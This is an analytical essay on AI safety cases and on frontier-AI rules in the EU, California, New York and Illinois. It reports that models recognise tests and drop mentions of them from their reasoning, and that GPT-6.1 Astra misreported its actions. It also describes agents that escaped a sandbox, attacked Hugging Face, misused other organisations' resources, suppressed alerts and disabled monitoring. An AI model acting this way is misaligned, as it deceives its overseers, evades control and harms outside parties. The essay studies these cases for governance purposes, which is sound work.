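For 3,000 tests without a failure, the highest plausible rate of misbehaviour in real use would be:

| Share of tests that the model recognises | Tests that still count | Upper bound on misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 50% | 1,500 | 0.2% |
| 90% | 300 | 1% |
| 99% | 30 | 10% |

A modest rate of recognition weakens the evidence only slightly, but a very high rate makes even thousands of tests almost worthless. The formula also assumes that the unrecognised tests resemble real use, but they may be the simplest ones. A model that recognises a test may still behave as it would have otherwise, in which case the results remain good evidence.

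The difficulty is measuring r. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and testers can count how often it mentions a test. This count is a minimum, because a model may respond to signs of a test without mentioning them. Training can also make the count less reliable. If a grader marked down reasoning that mentioned a test, the model would learn to leave the mention out, without necessarily changing what it does. OpenAI's guidelines therefore say that automated graders should not see the reasoning.

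A developer can also build tests from real tasks or study the model's internal workings, as Goodfire will. Records of actual use avoid much of the problem of models recognising tests, but they become available only after people have started to rely on the model. Test failures are still informative, so OpenAI had good reason to act when GPT-6.1 Astra misreported its actions in tests, whether or not the model had recognised that it was being tested.

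### Whether safety cases are the right tool

OpenAI's guidelines partly meet Feakins and colleagues' call to start safety cases early, because the guidelines apply before a training run continues. By then, though, the company has usually built and paid for the underlying model, and stopping is expensive. Feakins and colleagues' criticism of late safety cases applies more to Anthropic's report. METR began its official review on 6 March 2026 and published it on 8 May, when Opus 4.6 had been in public use for months.

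Greenblatt thinks that having to argue for safety distorts developers' judgement, and prefers risk reports, which at least allow a company to publish an uncomfortable answer. But Anthropic's survey showed the same distortion even though it was part of a risk report, so changing the type of document did not remove the incentive to argue for safety. The survey's title and wording presented it as a way to rule out a danger, and Anthropic sent follow-up messages only to employees whose answers counted against ruling it out.

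A more explicit argument might have helped. In a GSN diagram, the step from AI research to all other research would need its own claim and evidence, and a reviewer would have seen that the evidence was missing. METR found the gap without a diagram, but it had weeks and access to private material. Feakins and colleagues seem right on this point that established methods can help AI developers, although a diagram would not have fixed the survey.

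In *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, Long (2026) doubts that the methods transfer so easily. Long is a doctoral student in the safety assurance community at York, where Feakins and colleagues also work. Safety engineers begin by drawing a boundary around the system and stating the conditions in which people will use it. For SMIRK, those conditions were a country road in daylight. A frontier model in training has no comparable limits, and if it may be able to escape its sandbox, the developer also has to prove that the boundary holds. Long argues that applying the methods soon raises unsolved scientific questions about how capable AI systems behave. OpenAI makes a milder version of the point, saying that new levels of capability bring new complexity.

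Robinson's criticism is about culture. He resigned from OpenAI after three and a half years and argued in an Atlantic essay on 3 October that AI companies are not "nearly careful enough" and that new rules alone will not change this. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that he wants them to learn from nuclear engineering and aviation, where several safeguards have to fail before anyone gets hurt. He also cited a recent incident in which a "kill switch" failed to stop an AI agent. A safety case might well list that switch as a safeguard, and only a realistic test would show that it did not work.

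OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*. The measures OpenAI described in November support that, especially the decision to cut frontier training off from the internet. But they don't fully answer Robinson's complaint that OpenAI fixes problems after they appear, because most of the measures followed the Hugging Face incident. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, thezvi credits Anthropic with a considerable effort to build a safety culture but thinks many of its staff underestimate how hard the problems are.

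Company culture especially affects the dissenting report, because an employee has to write it. In early October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces a statement in which the company said that they had broken rules on sensitive information and that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. The researchers dispute this and say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but the researchers warned that the dismissals could make other staff less willing to speak openly. OpenAI could address that worry by publishing how many dissenting reports have led it to change or stop a training run, without naming who wrote them.

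## AI laws in Europe and the United States: what must be filed and who checks it

OpenAI and Anthropic wrote most of the documents in the previous section voluntarily. AI laws now require large developers to file some documents, but neither the EU AI Act nor SB 53, California's main law on frontier AI, requires a safety case by name. New York and Illinois built on California's approach, so their laws probably don't either. The closest equivalent is a report that developers send to the European Commission under a code of practice, because it must explain why the remaining risk is acceptable.

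| Rules | What the company files or publishes | What it must show | Who answers for it | Who can reject it before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Technical documentation and a declaration of conformity | The system meets the Act's requirements | The provider; a named person signs the declaration | An outside body in some cases, otherwise nobody |
| EU Code of Practice, most capable general-purpose models | Safety and Security Model Report | The remaining systemic risk is acceptable | The provider | Nobody |
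| California's SB 53 | Framework, transparency reports and summaries of risk assessments | How the developer manages catastrophic risk, and what it found | The developer | Nobody |
| New York's RAISE Act | Safety framework and incident reports | Much the same as in California | The developer | Nobody |

### High-risk systems in the EU

The EU AI Act of 2024 classes a system as high-risk by its use. The listed uses include screening job applicants, grading exams and assessing credit, so an agent that reads CVs and decides whom to interview would be high-risk. The Act also covers AI that serves as a safety component in some regulated products, such as lifts. The wholesaler's payment agent falls into neither group, so nobody would have to file anything for it, even though it pays out about £20 million a year.

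The provider of that recruitment agent must write technical documentation before selling the agent. The documentation describes the agent's design, training data, human oversight arrangements and tests. The people responsible for the tests must date and sign the test reports. The provider must also judge that the residual risk is acceptable, both for each hazard and overall.

The Act sets no numerical threshold for "acceptable". Suppose the agent wrongly rejects 4% of qualified applicants overall, but 9% of those returning from a career break. The provider must decide whether 9% is acceptable. The file must describe how the provider manages risk, but it need not include an argument showing an outside reader how the test results support that decision.

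For most of the listed uses, the provider also carries out the conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. Some biometric systems need an outside assessor, called a notified body, and AI in regulated products normally goes through the assessment the product already needs. If a provider follows the EU's official technical standards, its system is presumed to meet the requirements those standards cover.

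The provider then issues a declaration of conformity giving the signer's name and job title. As with an aircraft maker's declaration, the signer states that the system meets the rules but does not personally accept the residual risk. The Act's penalties are mainly fines on the company, whereas under Britain's self-driving law a nominated individual could go to prison. National authorities can later demand the file and order the provider to correct or withdraw the system.

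A substantial change to the system requires a new assessment. But if a system keeps learning after its release, changes that the provider planned and documented in advance don't count as substantial. American medical-device makers can similarly plan changes, but the FDA has to approve their plans, while the maker of the recruitment agent would approve its own.

None of these duties applies yet, because an amending law of July 2026 postponed them, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* in The National Law Review. The duties for the listed uses now start on 2 December 2027, a delay of 16 months, and those for AI in regulated products start on 2 August 2028, a delay of 12 months.

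### The report that comes closest to a safety case

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The strictest cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations. Providers of these models must assess and reduce that risk. They can show that they do so by following the Code of Practice. Otherwise, they must show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

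A provider that follows the Code sends a Safety and Security Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report's required contents match the parts of a safety case fairly well.

| Part of a safety case | Counterpart in the Model Report | What could still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim | The model's systemic risks are acceptable | Little |
| Operating conditions | A description of the model and its expected uses | Narrow limits, such as SMIRK's country road in daylight |
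| Acceptance criterion | Risk tiers and safety margins, chosen by the provider | A level of risk that someone else has set |
| Argument | A detailed justification for accepting the risk | A structure that ties each claim to its evidence |
| Evidence | Results of evaluations and tests of safeguards, with any outside evaluators' reports | Evidence about harms that the provider did not test for |
| Defeaters | Foreseeable conditions in which the justification would no longer hold | A list of present doubts, with an answer to each |
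| Sign-off | An account of how the provider decided to go ahead | A named person who accepts the residual risk |
| Change trigger | Regular reviews, and an update when something undermines the justification | A rule that use stops until the review is complete |

The entry on defeaters improves on the high-risk rules. A developer might justify releasing a model on the grounds that it cannot find new security holes without expert help. The developer would then have to name the conditions that would overturn this claim, such as a new software tool that supplies the missing expertise. But the entry covers conditions that may arise later, so a developer could leave out a doubt that already exists, such as one about a survey whose lowest answer was "Unlikely".

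OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* publicly explains how the company meets both the Code and SB 53. It says OpenAI documents why a model's systemic risks are acceptable and when that justification may fail. If the residual risk is too high, OpenAI does not deploy the model until further safeguards reduce that risk.

OpenAI sorts models into tiers by risk. In the second of its three tiers for cyberattacks, for example, a model substantially helps small organisations by removing obstacles to large-scale attacks. In the third, a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI has sometimes treated a threshold as crossed when it could not rule out that a model had reached it, which is a sensible way to handle weak evidence.

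These tiers describe what a model can do, but an acceptance criterion must also state how much harm OpenAI will tolerate from a tier 3 model after all the safeguards, and the framework gives no figure for that. The tiers for loss of control are weaker still, because OpenAI calls them exploratory except where they concern AI that improves itself. An attack like the one on Hugging Face in July 2026 is a loss of control, so a justification for accepting that kind of risk would rest on tiers that OpenAI says may change substantially. The least developed category is harmful manipulation, such as influence operations, where OpenAI says it is in the early stages of working out how to assess the risk.

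OpenAI decides every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It sees no need for an update if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the Code, or if OpenAI plans to release a more capable model within a month. The last exception could leave a developer without a current report if it cancels the planned release, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests.

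Two companies in the OpenAI group are responsible for the framework. OpenAI Ireland Limited is responsible for complying with the Code, and its board oversees systemic risk for EU purposes. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with SB 53. The framework does not name an individual who accepts the risk.

### What the Commission can do with a report

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and order a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. It can also fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It isn't clear from public information whether the Commission has yet used any of these powers on a frontier model.

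The European Commission does not approve models before release, so a weak argument delays a release only if an official reads it and acts. To check the argument, the official would have to trace a claim back to its evidence. For instance, if a report relied on monitors to catch misbehaving agents, the Commission could ask how many planted cases of misbehavior the monitors had missed, then have its own experts plant more.

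### California's SB 53

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has applied since January 2026 to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, and those with annual revenue above $500 million have the most duties. The law concerns catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

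A large developer has three regular filings.

- A framework, published online, describes how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors and manages the risks of its own internal use. The developer must review it every year.
- A transparency report, published when a new model comes out, summarises the risk assessments, their results and the part that outside evaluators played.
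- A confidential summary of any assessment of the risks of internal use goes to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months.

The developer must comply with its own framework, but the law does not set how strict the framework has to be. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to add extra safeguards to any model that scores above 80% on a test of hacking skill. It would break the law if it released a model that scored 85% without those safeguards. If the framework had set the threshold at 95%, the same release would comply.

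Developers can redact trade secrets and security details if they describe and justify each redaction and keep the full text for five years. The filing provisions do not require a named signatory or allow an official to reject a framework.

The law's strongest rule is probably its ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it. The ban covers public statements as well as filings, but exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. The Attorney General enforces the law, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of the revenue threshold for a large developer.

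In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), the American advocacy group ARI objects that the state has no systematic way to check compliance. ARI expects enforcement to depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The law does bar developers from punishing staff who work on these risks for reporting a serious danger. Large developers must also give these staff an anonymous internal reporting channel, but employees can only report what the company has noticed.

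#### An attack that might not count as an incident

The same weakness affects incident reports. A developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Both deadlines start when the developer discovers the incident, which may happen late or never if its monitoring is poor.

The definition of a reportable incident is also narrow, and can exclude attacks that engineers could learn a good deal from. An attack that injures nobody counts only if it causes catastrophic harm, or if the model deceives its developer to get round controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count. The Hugging Face attack caused no reported injuries and took place during a test of hacking skills, so whether OpenAI had to report it may depend on whether the agents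 deceived the company and whether the test was designed to provoke deception.

In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) are more favourable to the law. They see SB 53 as a way to collect evidence for later rules. The state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies then verify the claims. They also say that California needs to strengthen its system for assessing models and ensure that companies report enough about serious incidents. The state will need both before it can verify much, so this concedes much of ARI's point. According to the California Governor's Office (2025), the law requires the state's technology department to recommend updates every year.

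### Who may act as an auditor

In September 2026 California passed two laws about who checks AI systems. CIO Dive reports that AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. SB 813 lets the state designate "independent verification organisations" with proven expertise in assessing AI risks (GovBuddy, *SB 813*). A state agency has until 1 January 2028 to settle the criteria.

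Hiring one of these organisations is voluntary. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A developer might therefore pay for an audit to strengthen its defence, much as Aurora paid Edge Case for a review it wasn't obliged to have.

The agency must consider whether an auditor manages its conflicts of interest. The company being assessed may pay the auditor at market rates, but the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor must also be free of the company's control and have no operational or management dependence on it. A reviewer like Edge Case, which has its client's chief executive on its board, would have to persuade the agency that this creates no such dependence.

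The AI model an assessor uses can compromise its work, as money can. The California State Senate article *California is deciding who may verify AI* reports that METR investigated the Hugging Face attack using about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI and a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. A rule about fees might allow the credits, since they did not depend on the findings. The choice of model may matter more. If models in that family tend to classify a certain kind of misbehaviour as harmless, the investigator could miss that misbehaviour in the attack.

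A state that wants auditors with no ties to the AI companies will also have few experts to choose from. Of the people who worked on the Carnegie report, one writer has since moved to California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the filings, and another to Anthropic. One of its advisers is now at OpenAI. There is nothing improper in these moves.

Illinois goes further than California by requiring annual independent audits from 2028 under SB 315. How much these audits add depends on whether the auditor must judge safety or only confirm that the developer followed its own framework. An audit limited to confirming compliance would pass the company that wrote 95% instead of 80% in its framework. To judge whether 95% is safe enough, the auditor needs an acceptance criterion, and the developer's own framework is a poor source for one.

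New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, with developer registration starting in November 2026, according to WXXI News (2026). Like SB 53, it requires developers to publish a safety framework, but it gives them 72 hours to report an incident and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee them. That office could build up the expertise to question a framework, whereas California splits oversight between an emergency agency and the Attorney General's lawyers.

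### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, is a voluntary agreement about internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight. On 3 December the government and six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) set dates for it (CNA, 2026).

| Date | What the companies agreed |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety; announce how they will introduce internal controls |
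| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for those controls; "aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

The companies have four weeks to hire an auditor, who may start a month before there are agreed standards to audit against. The auditor could use that month to help make the standards strict and testable. For example, the controls should ensure that models do not access computer systems "in unexpected ways", but an auditor cannot test that until someone lists the systems a model is expected to use.

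Each of OpenAI's four outside assessors covers a particular topic, so OpenAI may still need a general auditor. Nobody can reject a company's controls under the Accord, and the government cannot fine a company for missing a deadline. But a company that publicly claims to comply takes on some legal risk, because a state can sue over a misleading claim.

### California's suit against OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta brought such a case on 16 November 2026. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* concerns the Hugging Face attack, which it says lasted about two and a half days. It alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and with constant oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs, in the weeks before the attack, that its agents had already escaped and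 were misusing other organisations' resources, and that OpenAI broke its own internal policies.

No court has ruled on these allegations, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). In a statement quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit seems to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address it.

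The state brings its two claims under the Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the law of public nuisance, both of which are older than SB 53. This may make the state's task easier. Under the Unfair Competition Law, it generally has to show that a statement was likely to deceive the public, even if the company believed it, whereas SB 53 excuses a reasonable statement made in good faith.

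To test the alleged assurance of constant oversight, the state's lawyers would have to establish what OpenAI said and when, then compare it with the alerts, staff rotas and network logs from the weeks before the attack. If alerts went unread for days, the assurance would look misleading. If staff read every alert but the agents had avoided triggering any, OpenAI could argue that it provided constant oversight, but that the oversight failed. The outcome could depend on records that no AI law requires the company to publish.

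The second possibility is realistic. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) notes that, according to the complaint, OpenAI also reported in early October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. The statement "we monitor our agents" in a filing would be accurate when written but wrong once an agent had switched the monitor off. OpenAI's framework similarly states that it runs models in a sandbox "with restricted egress by default", meaning limited access to outside networks. That can be an accurate description of the settings and still give a reader little evidence of whether a capable model could get out.

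A proper safety case would make such disputes easier to settle because it would record the claim, the evidence and the known doubts, with their dates. That record could help an honest company prove it acted reasonably, but it could also show that managers knew about a flaw in the sandbox and went ahead. Company lawyers may therefore prefer vague documents, just as SMIRK's industrial partners avoided putting their names on anything that suggested liability.

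The state has had trouble getting the underlying records. The California Attorney General's Office served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September as part of an ongoing investigation (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The complaint says that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and that it admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That figure comes from OpenAI's own reporting to the state and does not mean 80 confirmed cyberattacks. If it is right, regulators could learn from many more events than the few that become public.

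The state wants court orders changing how OpenAI works, the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 violations, the two named companies would together owe $400,000. If it counted each of a million misled customers as a violation, each company would owe $2.5 billion. Until a court decides how to count violations, the orders and the surrender of profits are probably the bigger threat.

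If the case goes ahead, the state can ask the court to make OpenAI hand over test logs and have its employees answer questions under oath. That would check OpenAI's statements far more thoroughly than anyone checks an SB 53 filing. But the state sued four months after the attack and the case could take years, so OpenAI will probably have replaced the models by the time a court decides whether its statements about them were misleading.
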